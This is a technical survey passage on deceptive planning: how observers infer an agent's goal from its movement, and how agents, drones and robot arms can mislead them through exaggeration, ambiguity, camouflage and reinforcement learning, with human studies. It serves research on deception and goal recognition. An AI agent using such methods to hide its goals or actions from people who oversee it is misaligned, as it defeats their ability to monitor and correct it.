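The problem is usually easier if the cops' rule can change at every step. If they instead use one of just two possible rules throughout, finding the policy that does best against the worse of the two is NP-hard in general, as Grand-Clément notes, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large problem. When the rule can change, dynamic programming can usually pick the worst value separately for each situation. Ornik and Topcu also prefer this version because it covers cops whose learning rate depends on everything that has happened so far, as long as the rate stays within the range.

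The drawback is excessive caution. While the robber is at the bank, the worst value of the learning rate $p$ is 0.2, because the cops discover the truth sooner. While it is misleading them, the worst value is 0.05, because they keep their correct belief for longer. Cops with a single learning rate can't have both values. By the earlier cycle calculation, cops who switched between them would hold the robber to about 1.2 per step. In the simulation, the cops had $p = 0.1$ throughout, and the cautious policy earned about 3.5.

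Ornik and Topcu attribute the small loss to the simplicity of the problem. The robber does best to go to the bank, wait to be discovered, mislead the cops and return, however fast the cops learn within this range. Since the robber can see the cops' guess, it doesn't need to know $p$ to tell when to leave.

They also tested a robber who is wrong about how fast the cops learn. They computed the best policy for a learning rate of $p = 0.1$, ran it against cops with other rates, and compared it with the best policy for the true rate. Small errors made little difference beyond random variation, but errors above 0.1 caused clear and sometimes large losses. Since $p$ cannot be negative, an error that large means the cops learn faster than the robber expects. If the true value were 0.6, each extra step of waiting would lose 2 on average.

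These results suggest that worst-case planning isn't worthwhile here. The whole range from 0.05 to 0.2 lies within the margin where a wrong estimate did little harm. The cautious robber gave up about 0.4 per step to guard against mistakes that would have made almost no difference, at least if the cops' learning rate is constant. A wider range would have been a better test, since a robber that doesn't know whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.6 could lose much more by guessing wrong.

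### Not knowing what success is worth

The robber may also be unsure how much money is in the bank. In this simulation, it expects a successful step to pay anything from 1 to 20, possibly a different amount each time. The worst case is always the lowest amount, so the robber can set the reward to 1 and solve an ordinary MDP. The true reward was 10, and the resulting policy again averaged about 3.5.

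Ornik and Topcu again explain this by saying that the robber has little reason to change its general behaviour. That is harder to reconcile with the numbers here. A robber who expects 1 for success and −10 for discovery loses 0.1 on average by waiting another step, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so it should not wait at all. But it could use the loophole in the cops' rule. If it stepped off the bank away from a decoy and then back on, it would approach both banks at once and run a risk of only 0.05 on each return. Repeating this until discovery would earn roughly 3.6 per step when the true reward is 10. This is close to the reported figure, but Ornik and Topcu do not describe the policy's movements, so it is a guess that the policy uses the loophole.

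Ornik and Topcu set aside the case where the reward is unknown but fixed for the whole run. They consider it generally infeasible to compute, because the usual approach minimises the agent's greatest possible regret, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned. Grand-Clément shows that maximising the worst-case total reward is much easier. To get the total, you multiply how often the agent takes each action in each state by the reward for doing so, then add up the results. The total is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, and if there is a finite list of possible reward functions, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

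### Hiding a position

In Ornik and Topcu's camouflage example, the agent hides its position instead of its goal. On the 5 × 5 grid, the agent's 25 possible positions and the adversary's 25 possible guesses give 625 combinations. With nobody watching, the agent would earn 10 per step at the goal, 5 one square away, and less further out. It earns nothing while the adversary's guess is within one square of its true position. Each step under camouflage reduces its reward by 5. If the camouflage works, the adversary continues to believe the agent is at its last observed position.

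The nominal policy never uses camouflage, so the adversary always knows where the agent is and the agent earns nothing. Under the optimal policy, the agent hides at the goal, leaves openly once spotted, and then sneaks back.

Each hidden step at the goal yields 10 − 5 = 5. The camouflage fails one time in ten, so a stay lasts about ten steps and yields about 50. To start again, the agent only has to let the adversary see it two squares away. Walking out needs no camouflage, so it subtracts nothing, and the two hidden steps back subtract 10, much less than a stay yields. Being seen there helps the agent because the old sighting protects it after it returns to the goal.

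In this example the agent has to give something up to stay hidden. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, study an opponent that has a limited sensor budget and chooses which sensors to use at each step. It favours sensors that reduce its uncertainty about states where a wrong decision would do it serious harm. This is sensible if its assumptions about the deceiver are right, but the deceiver can do something unexpected where the opponent has chosen not to look.

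In one example, a defender guards a line and an attacker tries to cross it as far from the defender as possible. The defender chooses to measure how close the attacker is to the line and so misses sideways movement, which means the attacker can gain an advantage by drifting to one side. The defender's observations remain consistent with its mistaken belief, so it has no reason to change sensors.

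### An adversary with no memory

Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that both adversaries are easy to fool because they have no memory. A real police force would remember catching someone at the same bank the day before, but in a 2,000-step run with cycles of about 20 steps, these cops correctly identify the bank around a hundred times and abandon that conclusion each time.

Ornik and Topcu defend the examples by saying that both adversaries eventually learn the truth about an agent that follows the nominal policy, and that the deceptive policies match what a person would try in the same position. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does little to justify the size of the rewards. If the cops stopped changing their minds after identifying the same bank three times, a robber who followed the usual cycle would make about 240 in total, compared with about 7,800 over 2,000 steps against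 the forgetful cops.

Ornik and Topcu suggest testing deception against better learners, particularly online inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour as it moves. They also propose an agent that first learns about its adversary and then uses that knowledge to deceive it. Later work, such as *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), studies observers that learn from one encounter to the next.

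## How does an observer guess a goal from movement, and how can a path mislead it?

The cops in Ornik and Topcu's robbery example consider only the robber's last move. A better observer considers the whole route and guesses the destination for which it wastes the least time. Suppose the hospital and the harbour are each 10 minutes from the warehouse, and after 6 minutes the drone is 4 minutes from the hospital and 12 from the harbour. The whole trip would take 10 minutes to the hospital, the same as a direct flight, but 18 minutes to the harbour, 8 more than a direct flight, so the hospital is the better guess.

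Computer scientists call this inference *goal recognition*. Older systems mostly matched behaviour against a library of known plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds an optimal way to reach a given goal. The method keeps a goal as a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it contains all the observed actions, and rules it out otherwise.

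One wasted move can therefore make the 2009 method rule out the agent's true goal. Ramírez and Geffner's second paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), gives an example in which an agent wanders across an 11 × 11 grid containing six candidate goals. Its path is not a shortest route to any of them, so the method rules out all six, including the one the agent reaches.

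### Scoring goals by wasted effort

The 2010 method gives every goal a probability instead. For each goal $G$, the planner finds the cost $c(G,O)$ of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the cost $c(G,\bar O)$ of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them, $\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)$, determines how well the goal explains the observations:

$$\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(\bar O\mid G)} = e^{-\beta\Delta}.$$

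The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to choose efficient plans. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior. For the wandering agent, three goals are tied as the most probable at first, and the true goal becomes the single most probable one only after step 11.

The difference can be negative. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally starts by going straight up, with one goal directly above it and two others above it to the left and right. This move is on a shortest route to all three. But an agent heading for a side goal could have taken an equally short route that starts sideways, while any route to the middle goal that doesn't start upward is at least 2 steps longer. So $\Delta$ is −2 for the middle goal and 0 for the others. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the middle goal gets a probability of 0.47 and the side goals get 0.27 each.

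Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. In each domain, they used 15 problems for each share of the agent's actions that the observer could see. When the observer saw half of the actions and the planner found exact costs, the true goal was always among the most likely goals. The agents had no reason to hide their goals, and some took inefficient routes.

The method's one approximation is to compare only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and the observations fit one of them, the odds of seeing those observations should be 1 to 3, but the formula makes them even.

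### Why the route already flown drops out

On a map the calculation becomes much simpler. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, replace the cheapest plan that avoids the observations with the cheapest route from the start, which is nearly always the same thing. The cost of a route through the observed points is then the cost of the part already flown plus the cost of the part still to come. The part already flown is the same whichever depot the drone is heading for, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. What remains for each goal $g$ is

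$$\text{cost}(n,g) - \text{cost}(s,g),$$

where $s$ is the start and $n$ the current position. The lower this number, the likelier the goal. In the opening example it is 4 − 10 = −6 for the hospital and 12 − 10 = 2 for the harbour.

Masters and Sardina prove that the simpler formula ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 formula, except when the observations fit optimal routes to several goals and every route to at least one of those goals must include the observations. This exception applies to the agent that goes straight up, and the simpler formula rates all three of its goals as equally likely.

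They call the result counter-intuitive because the observer can ignore the path taken between the start and the current position. In their example, a traveller criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a newspaper and coffee. A guard who knows which door the traveller used and sees them once can rank the boarding gates by likelihood as well as a guard who followed them the whole way. The guards could prepare a map in advance showing the most likely gate for every spot in the terminal.

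This observer also makes planning easier for a deceiver. Planning against a Bayesian observer is usually hard because the observer can hold many different beliefs when the agent is on the same square. Here the square determines the belief, so a controller planning over 100 squares still has only 100 cases to consider when it accounts for the observer.

However, the observer learns nothing from suspicious behaviour. It assigns the same goal probabilities to a drone that has circled the harbour three times as to one that flew directly to the same point. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes an observer that measures how inefficiently the agent has behaved and adjusts its confidence accordingly.

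### The last deceptive point

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) use this kind of observer to work out how far an agent can get before its goal becomes obvious. They call a step truthful if the true goal is more likely than every other candidate at that point, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The *last deceptive point* of a path is the point after which every step is truthful. With equal priors, every path has one, even if it is only the starting point.

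An agent benefits from a late last deceptive point, the point after which its path stops being deceptive. Counting steps is a poor way to measure lateness because an agent could delay this point indefinitely by flying in circles. Masters and Sardina compare a path that stops being deceptive after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, and one that stops after 203 steps, with 10 to go. The second is more useful because the agent is almost at its goal when the observer identifies it. Masters and Sardina therefore measure lateness by how much closer the agent is to its true goal at the last deceptive point than at the start.

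There is a limit to how close it can get. Write $a$ for the cost from the start to the true goal, $b$ for the cost from the start to the decoy, and $c$ for the cost between the two goals. Suppose the agent is at a distance $r$ from the true goal. If routes cost the same in both directions, it must be at least $c - r$ from the decoy, because otherwise there would be a shortcut between the goals. The step is deceptive only if the decoy's cost difference is no larger than the true goal's:

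$$\text{cost}(n,\text{decoy}) - b \;\le\; r - a.$$

The left side is at least $c - r - b$, so a deceptive step requires $c - r - b \le r - a$, which rearranges to

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{c + a - b}{2}.$$

The radius is half of [cost(true goal, decoy) + cost(start, true goal) − cost(start, decoy)]. Within this radius, the true goal is always the most likely. If there are several decoys, the limit is the smallest radius that any of them gives.

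Suppose both depots are 10 minutes from the warehouse and 8 minutes apart. The radius is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4 minutes, and the best last deceptive point is halfway between the depots. On open ground, the drone can reach it by flying along the line midway between them, where both depots always look equally likely. That takes about 9.2 minutes and the last leg to the hospital takes 4, so the whole trip takes about 13.2 minutes instead of 10. Flying to the harbour first and then across to the hospital would take 18 minutes and would get the drone no closer to the hospital before the observer worked out its goal.

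The radius depends heavily on the map. For goals that are 8 and 11 from the start and 9 apart, it is 3 around the nearer goal and 6 around the farther one. The two radii always add up to the distance between the goals. The observer can recognize the farther goal sooner because it compares the agent's progress toward each goal, and an agent halfway between them has come 6.5 closer to the farther one but only 3.5 closer to the nearer one.

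If the hospital lies on the shortest route to the harbour, its radius is zero, and a drone bound for the hospital can fly straight there without revealing its goal until it stops. If the harbour lies on the way to the hospital, the hospital becomes the most likely goal as soon as the drone passes the harbour. If the depots are in opposite directions from the warehouse, the drone's first move reveals its goal.

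Being outside the radius does not guarantee deception. In one of Masters and Sardina's grids, the true goal is the most likely one at a square about 10 units away from it, while a decoy is more likely at another square only 4 units away. A deceptive route therefore has to approach the radius through squares where a decoy is more likely than the true goal.

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of finding such a route on 50 problems based on video-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals. They checked whether the routes were still deceptive at various points before the radius.

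| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy, then to the true goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Directly to the best last deceptive point, then on | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the decoy side where there is a choice | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful square | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

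Avoiding truthful squares was as deceptive as going via the decoy, but the path was only 15% longer than the shortest route, compared with 74% via the decoy. Computing that path took about a thousand times as long as computing the one via the decoy, mostly because the program calculated the probabilities during the search instead of looking them up on a map prepared in advance.

Visiting the decoy has another weakness. Masters and Sardina point out that a person who sees the agent reach the decoy and keep going will immediately conclude that the decoy was not the goal. The automated observer does not account for the agent's failure to stop, so it stays fooled until the agent reaches the radius.

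They call their observer naive because it does not expect deception. They consider this assumption reasonable for a first or only encounter, but expect an observer to adapt over repeated encounters.

### An observer who expects some inefficiency

So far, a step counts as deceptive whether the decoy is only slightly more likely than the true goal or almost certain. The planning also assumes that every move succeeds, and *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that the approach does not generalise to MDPs. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) addresses both problems with an observer based on the principle of *maximum entropy*.

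Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The observer assumes that an agent heading for goal $G$ chooses its policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_o^{\,t-1}\,(c_t - \alpha H_t)\Big],$$

while reaching $G$ with the highest possible probability. Here $c_t$ is the cost of the move at step $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step, and $\gamma_o$ is a discount just below 1 that keeps the sum finite. The *efficiency parameter* $\alpha$ determines how much randomness the observer expects. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the observer expects only cheapest routes, and a very large $\alpha$ means it expects aimless wandering.

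If moves always succeed, the probability of a complete route is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}/\alpha}$. A route that costs 2 more than another is therefore 0.14 times as likely when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.61 times as likely when $\alpha = 4$.

To turn this into a guess about the goal, the observer needs a value $V_G(s)$ for every square. This is roughly minus the cost of getting from $s$ to $G$, raised somewhat if there are many good routes. It thus takes account of the alternative routes that Ramírez and Geffner's approximation ignores. The probability of goal $G$ is approximately

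$$\Pr(G\mid s_1,s_T) \approx \frac{e^{(V_G(s_T)-V_G(s_1))/\alpha}\,\Pr(G)}{\sum_{G'} e^{(V_{G'}(s_T)-V_{G'}(s_1))/\alpha}\,\Pr(G')},$$

where $s_1$ is the start and $s_T$ the current square. (The published formula omits the division by $\alpha$, although the definitions leading up to it require one.) The cost of the route already flown has cancelled again, so the controller can calculate the observer's belief for every square before departure.

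For example, both depots were 10 away at the start, and the hospital is now 8 away and the harbour 6. Approximate each value by minus the distance. The drone has come 2 closer to the hospital and 4 closer to the harbour, so with equal priors the probability of the harbour is

$$\frac{e^{4/\alpha}}{e^{4/\alpha}+e^{2/\alpha}}.$$

This is 0.88 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.62 for $\alpha = 4$. In this approximation, $1/\alpha$ plays the same role as Ramírez and Geffner's $\beta$, and the goals have the same ranking that Masters and Sardina use. Changing $\alpha$ changes the observer's confidence but not which depot it considers more likely.

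The controller has to know $\alpha$ and the costs the observer assumes. Savas and colleagues describe knowledge of the costs as a standard assumption and leave to future work the question of how sensitive the deceptive policies are to errors in the observer model. If an attacker simply ambushes the more likely depot, the same feint would probably work for a fairly wide range of $\alpha$.

### Exaggeration and ambiguity

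The agent can mislead this observer by making a decoy look likelier than the true goal, which is *exaggeration*, or by making all the candidates look about equally likely, which is *ambiguity*. Savas and colleagues write each as a cost that the agent pays at every step before it reaches a goal. With $G^\star$ for the true goal, the cost for exaggeration is

$$f = 1 + \Pr(G^\star) - \max_{G\neq G^\star}\Pr(G),$$

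and the cost for ambiguity is

$$f = \sum_{G}\sum_{G'}\big|\Pr(G)-\Pr(G')\big|.$$

With two depots, the costs are:

| Observer's belief in the true goal | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.52 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.52 |

A drone flying to the hospital can exaggerate, which works best when the observer is almost certain that it is heading for the harbour. If the drone is instead trying to keep the observer unsure between the two, that near-certainty is as bad as revealing the hospital.

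With more than two candidates, the exaggeration formula includes only the most likely decoy. If there are four depots and the observer gives the true one a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, the cost is 0.8. If the observer instead gives the true depot 0.3 and a single decoy 0.7, the cost falls to 0.6, so the second case is rated as better deception even though the true depot has become three times as likely. This rating makes sense against an attacker who sends everybody to the most likely depot. But if the attacker divides people in proportion to the probabilities, the second case would put three times as many of them in the drone's way.

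The agent adds up these costs over the whole trip, so a long detour has a high total cost even if every step of it is fairly deceptive. To allow longer detours, Savas and colleagues multiply the cost at each square $s$ by $\gamma_a^{T_{\min}(s)}$, where $T_{\min}(s)$ is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to reach that square from the start. With $\gamma_a = 0.8$, a square 10 steps away has 11% of its original cost, so time spent far from the start adds little to the total.

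### The two linear programs

A *linear program* finds the best values for a set of variables when the objective is a weighted sum of those variables and each constraint limits such a sum. The solution is optimal for the whole map, whereas a method that gradually improves a route may stop at one that is only better than similar routes.

The variables are the expected number of times $x(s,a)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in square $s$, rather than the policy itself. Suppose a drone can leave the warehouse directly through square A or go around through B and then C. The exaggeration costs are 1 at the warehouse, 1.5 at A, 0.4 at B and 0.8 at C. The direct route has a total cost of 2.5. If the drone tries to go around, the wind pushes it into A one time in ten, so it visits A 0.1 times on average, and B and C 0.9 times each. The expected total is 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.23,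 so going around is better.

In general, with $g(s,a)$ for the discounted deception cost, the first program minimises

$$\sum_{s,a} g(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The numbers of visits have to describe a possible journey. Savas and colleagues ensure this with a flow balance for every square,

$$\sum_a x(s,a) - \sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\,x(s',a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is the start}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

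The first sum counts departures from the square and the second counts arrivals. They must be equal everywhere except at the start, which the agent leaves once more than it enters. In the example, the drone enters and leaves B 0.9 times on average.

Another constraint makes the agent do its job:

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s,a,G^\star) = R_{\max}(G^\star).$$

The left side is the probability of reaching the true goal, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest probability that any policy can achieve. If the drone can arrive at most 95% of the time in bad weather, it has to fly a route that achieves 95%, even if a riskier route would be much more deceptive.

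The solution can still contain unnecessary delays. The ambiguity cost is zero on the line midway between two depots, so a drone could fly up and down it repeatedly without increasing the total cost. A second linear program removes these delays by finding the quickest of the most deceptive routes. It keeps the same constraints, fixes the deception cost at the minimum found by the first program, and minimises the total number of visits.

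The policy's probability of taking an action in a square is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, divided by its expected number of visits to the square. If the drone is expected to visit a junction twice and turn north there 0.5 times, it should turn north with probability 0.25 on each visit.

The programs are small because the observer's belief depends only on the agent's current square. For a map with 100 squares and four possible moves from each, a program has at most 400 variables. This is a special case of Ornik and Topcu's planning problem in which the belief adds no extra states.

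### When the shortest path is best

Savas and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\gamma_a$ on a small grid with two goals and some obstacles. With $\alpha$ at 1 or below and no discount, the exaggerating agent only has to avoid the squares on the shortest routes to its true goal. An observer who expects near-perfect efficiency would expect an agent heading for that goal to stay on those squares.

At $\alpha = 5$, a small deviation is no longer convincing, and the agent moves closer to the decoy. At $\alpha = 6$ with $\gamma_a = 0.8$, it goes to the decoy first. But at $\alpha = 20$ and above, it takes a shortest path to the true goal and doesn't try to deceive.

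An observer who expects random behaviour learns nothing from movement and considers the goals about equally likely wherever the agent is. With equal priors, the exaggeration cost is then 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 on every square, so the route with the lowest total cost is the one with the fewest steps. The ambiguity cost is zero everywhere, so every route satisfies the first program equally well and the second program picks the shortest.

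The threshold of $\alpha = 20$ applies only to this grid, where each move costs 10, so 20 is the cost of two moves. If each move cost 1, the same behaviour would begin at $\alpha = 2$.

Ambiguous agents follow a similar pattern. At low $\alpha$, the agent stays level with both goals as long as it can without leaving the shortest routes. At $\alpha = 8$, it can stay level longer, and longer still when $\gamma_a$ is 0.8 or 0.7. Once the observer expects randomness, the agent again takes a shortest path.

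### A deadline in Manhattan

An agent needs time for a detour to mislead even a gullible observer. Savas and colleagues show this on Manhattan's road network, using Uber's traffic speed data. Travel times are uncertain, so the state includes the elapsed time, in half-minute steps. Being at a junction after 12 minutes is a different state from being there after 15. The requirement to arrive on time then takes the same form as the requirement to arrive at all, so the linear programs can handle it.

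The agent has one true goal and one decoy, and must reach the true goal by the deadline with a probability of at least 0.8. With a 30-minute deadline, it follows a shortest route because the risk of delay leaves no time for a detour. With 40 minutes, it can exaggerate by heading for the decoy before going to its true goal.

Savas and colleagues report only these two limits, so deception becomes possible somewhere between them. That point also depends on the required probability of arriving on time, since an agent that could be late half the time would have more time to spare. The observer in this model does not know the deadline. An observer who did could work out that a 30-minute trip left no time for deception and trust the route as a guide to the real goal.

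### Planning only a few moves ahead

If a road closes or the goal changes, the linear programs have to be solved again for the rest of the route. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) instead trains a neural network to choose moves based on the agent's immediate surroundings, using the linear-programming solution as a training signal.

*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) presents a planner that needs no training. In the main single-agent experiments, it looks three moves ahead, so with four possible directions it compares at most 64 sequences. It gives each sequence a cost $C$, picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda C}$, and plans again after the agent moves. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the randomness. Obstacles get an infinite cost, so the agent can avoid them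 as soon as they come into range.

The deception costs use distances instead of an observer's probabilities. The exaggeration cost rewards each move towards the decoy, and the ambiguity cost penalises any difference between the agent's distances to the two goals. The weights can change during the trip so the agent favours the decoy at first and the true goal later.

When the short-range planner's randomness was low, it closely followed the linear program's route on one of Savas and colleagues' grids. Fang and colleagues had tuned the planner's parameters for this comparison, which covered a single route. The result shows that looking three moves ahead can reproduce the optimal route, but not that the planner would find an optimal route on an unfamiliar map without tuning.

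All these planners assume that the agent's movements are visible. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), work on hiding a goal commonly gives the observer complete knowledge of the trajectory. But the observers described here can rank the goals from only the starting point and one sighting. Flying part of the way unseen therefore helps the drone only if the attacker does not see it again before it reaches the depot.

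## Does deceptive movement fool people, and observers that learn?

The planners described so far mislead a simulated observer whose formula the controller already knows, so whether their paths also mislead people has to be tested. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) ran seven studies on this in *Deceptive robot motion*. They began by asking six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc moving towards one of several goals. In scenes with two goals, the novices exaggerated the path towards the decoy 67% of the time, switched back and forth between the goals 14% of the time, and kept the path ambiguous 5% of the time.

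Dragan and colleagues then wrote a program that generates such paths by *gradient descent*. It starts with the straight line to the true goal and bends it in small steps, each lowering the probability that a model observer assigns to that goal. Like the observers in the previous section, this one bases its probabilities on wasted effort.

### Which movements mislead people most?

For the first test, Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people online. Each watched one video of the disc, cut off at one of three moments, and guessed where it was going. The disc followed the straight line, the program's path, the animator's path or a novice's path. Removing those who failed a control question left 234 people.

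All three deceptive paths caused significantly more wrong guesses than the straight line. They worked about equally well in the middle of the trip, but not near the end. By the last cut-off, the program's path had begun to turn towards the true goal, and 65% of viewers guessed correctly. The novice's path, which hovered around the decoy before leaving it, fooled people for longer than either of the others. The program was unlikely to produce a path like this because its method favours smooth curves.

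The next study compared exaggeration, ambiguity and switching at six cut-offs, using 313 usable answers from 360 recruits. Exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant. The model predicts this order for two goals. A perfectly ambiguous path leaves people to guess, so half should be right, while an exaggerated path can make nearly everyone wrong. But ambiguity misled people somewhat more than the model predicted. A surprising number of people who saw the disc travel straight up the middle were very confident that it was heading for one side.

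The program also worked when it controlled a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. In a study of 120 people, its deceptive reach caused far more wrong guesses than a direct one. Some viewers explained away the evidence against their first guess. When the arm finally swung towards the true bottle, one viewer thought it was only adjusting its angle to grasp the other bottle. The model observers in the previous section don't make this mistake because they don't commit to a first guess.

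### Do the linear programs do better?

Savas and colleagues tested their linear-programming method on people in two online studies. They used only exaggerated paths, citing the result from Dragan and colleagues. Each participant saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path and guessed the goal. Each combination of method and cut-off had 20 participants.

The first study tested 320 participants on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and two goals. It compared the linear program with gradient descent, the shortest path, and Masters and Sardina's simple method of visiting the decoy first. The linear program caused wrong guesses about 10 times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as gradient descent. Visiting the decoy first also significantly outperformed the shortest path and gradient descent. On this map, the gradient-descent path was only a local improvement on the shortest path and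 revealed the goal soon after the first quarter.

The factor of 10 is imprecise. Eighty people saw each method's path, so the shortest path fooled at most about a tenth of them, or 8 people. A few different answers would have changed the ratio considerably.

The published statistics also contain an error or omission. A comparison of four methods has 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of methods, and 320 people in 16 groups leave 304 residual degrees of freedom. Savas and colleagues report 2 and 228, which fit three methods and 240 people. They may have left out a method or printed figures from their second study, which had that design. The separate pairwise comparisons do cover all four methods and show a significant advantage for the linear program over gradient descent and the shortest path, so the main conclusion probably stands.

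The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. The decoy nearest the true goal lay on the way to it, so visiting that decoy first meant taking the shortest path. Unsurprisingly, the linear program fooled significantly more people than that path did. The linear program did not differ significantly from gradient descent when people made one guess. Savas and colleagues also asked which goal each person thought was second most likely, and the linear program then did significantly better than gradient descent, because many people who saw the gradient-descent path named the true goal second.

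An attacker with enough people to guard two depots can act on two guesses. Someone choosing at random among four goals would miss the true one 75% of the time with one guess and 50% of the time with two. A path that makes only the first guess wrong gives little protection against such an attacker.

Savas and colleagues used one map in each study and chose it to expose a weakness they expected in the other methods. The results show that those weaknesses are real and that people notice them, but not how often the linear program would outperform those methods on ordinary maps.

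### What happens when people expect a trick?

In all these tests, participants each saw one path, had no particular reason to suspect deception, and lost nothing by guessing wrong. These conditions are suitable for testing whether a path looks convincing, but an attacker planning an ambush would be more suspicious and try harder to guess correctly.

A few studies changed one of these conditions. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against the robot arm, in which they scored points by grabbing the arm's target bottle before the arm did. The arm moved without deception in two practice rounds and deceptively after that. Five of the 12 thought the misleading movement was unintentional, and some of them assumed the arm had to move that way. Players trusted the robot less afterwards and rated it a better adversary. With so few players, the study is weak evidence of how much having something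 at stake improves people's guesses.

*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) recruited 320 people and told half of them about the deception in advance. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues told all 69 participants that an agent might try to hide its destination, then showed each of them 38 partial paths on maps with three or five candidate goals. Some paths were honest. Others came from an agent that kept several goals plausible or from one that mixed in moves that made little sense for any goal.

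After a quarter of the path, people did little better than chance, even when the agent was honest, and on average they considered a false goal more likely than the true one. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected a feint and so read honest movement as a trick. If so, warning observers about deception can help the agent, since a suspicious observer may also distrust a drone flying straight to its depot.

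The deceptive paths still misled people after three quarters of the trip, when they no longer fooled the computer model used for comparison. But with three goals, people were no better at that point at identifying an honest agent's goal than the ambiguous agent's. They were also generally less accurate than the model, so part of the effect may come from the difficulty of judging distances on a map. Participants received a flat $4 and spent about 18 seconds on each path. The study had no unwarned group seeing the same paths, so it cannot separate the effects of suspicion from those of carelessness.

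### Learning to deceive by trial and error

Liu and colleagues mainly aimed to produce deception with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent finds a policy by acting and receiving rewards. The linear programs require the probability of every possible result of every move. A *model-free* learner does without these probabilities and directly estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards.

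The ambiguity method from 2021 uses a separate $Q$ for each candidate goal. For each goal $g$, it adds up how much worse the agent's moves were than the best available ones:

$$\Delta_g = \sum_t \Big(Q_g(s_t,a_t) - \max_a Q_g(s_t,a)\Big).$$

The presumed observer gives each goal a probability proportional to its prior times $e^{\Delta_g}$, so it also favours the goals for which the agent's movement so far has been least wasteful.

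Suppose a drone bound for the hospital has these estimates at a junction:

| Move | $Q$ for the hospital | $Q$ for the harbour | Observer's belief in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 86 | 0.98 |
| Straight on | 89 | 89 | 0.50 |
| South | 86 | 90 | 0.02 |

The beliefs assume equal priors and no earlier moves. The method first discards any move that makes too little progress towards the true goal, then picks the remaining move that leaves the observer most uncertain. Here the drone goes straight on, which has a cost 1 higher than flying north.

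In their path-planning tests, Liu and colleagues calculated the $Q$ values from a known map. Two years later, in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Alan Lewis and Tim Miller found that the method breaks down when the agent has to learn these values by trial and error. Each $Q$ comes from a separate learner that practises travelling honestly to its own goal, so it becomes familiar mainly with the routes there. A drone that hides whether it is going to the hospital or the harbour flies between those routes, where neither learner has much experience. The $Q$ estimates there are poor, so the drone wanders and sometimes never arrives.

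Lewis and Miller fixed this by training the learners on deceptive routes. At each step, every learner proposes a move, and the agent chooses among the proposals according to how uncertain they would leave the observer. All the learners then update their estimates from the result, whichever one proposed the move. The choice is fairly random at first, because early estimates are unreliable, and becomes less random as training continues. Since the agent compares only one proposal per goal, the method also works when there are infinitely many possible moves, such as combinations of speed and direction.

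With this change, the agent's routes were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the older method trained without a model. Against an observer that only watched, the agent was about as deceptive as the version calculated from a known map. In some tests the older method appeared more deceptive, but only because its agent never reached the goal and so never revealed it.

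Lewis and Miller also tested the agents against a simulated pirate, which heads for whichever goal seems most likely to be the agent's and tries to get there first. On the grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and the new deceptive agent in 54.0%. It caught the agent using the older method without a model in 79.5%, so that agent did worse than the honest one.

Lewis and Miller found two reasons why the improvement was only about 10 percentage points, even though the agent hid its goal so well. Sometimes the agent made a detour that lowered the pirate's confidence in the true goal from, say, 90% to 70%, which did not change where the pirate was going. At other times it convinced the pirate that a decoy was the goal, but the decoy lay on the pirate's way to the true goal. In both cases the deception delayed the agent but not the pirate. An agent would need to take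 the pirate's position into account to avoid these mistakes.

### What happens when the same observer returns?

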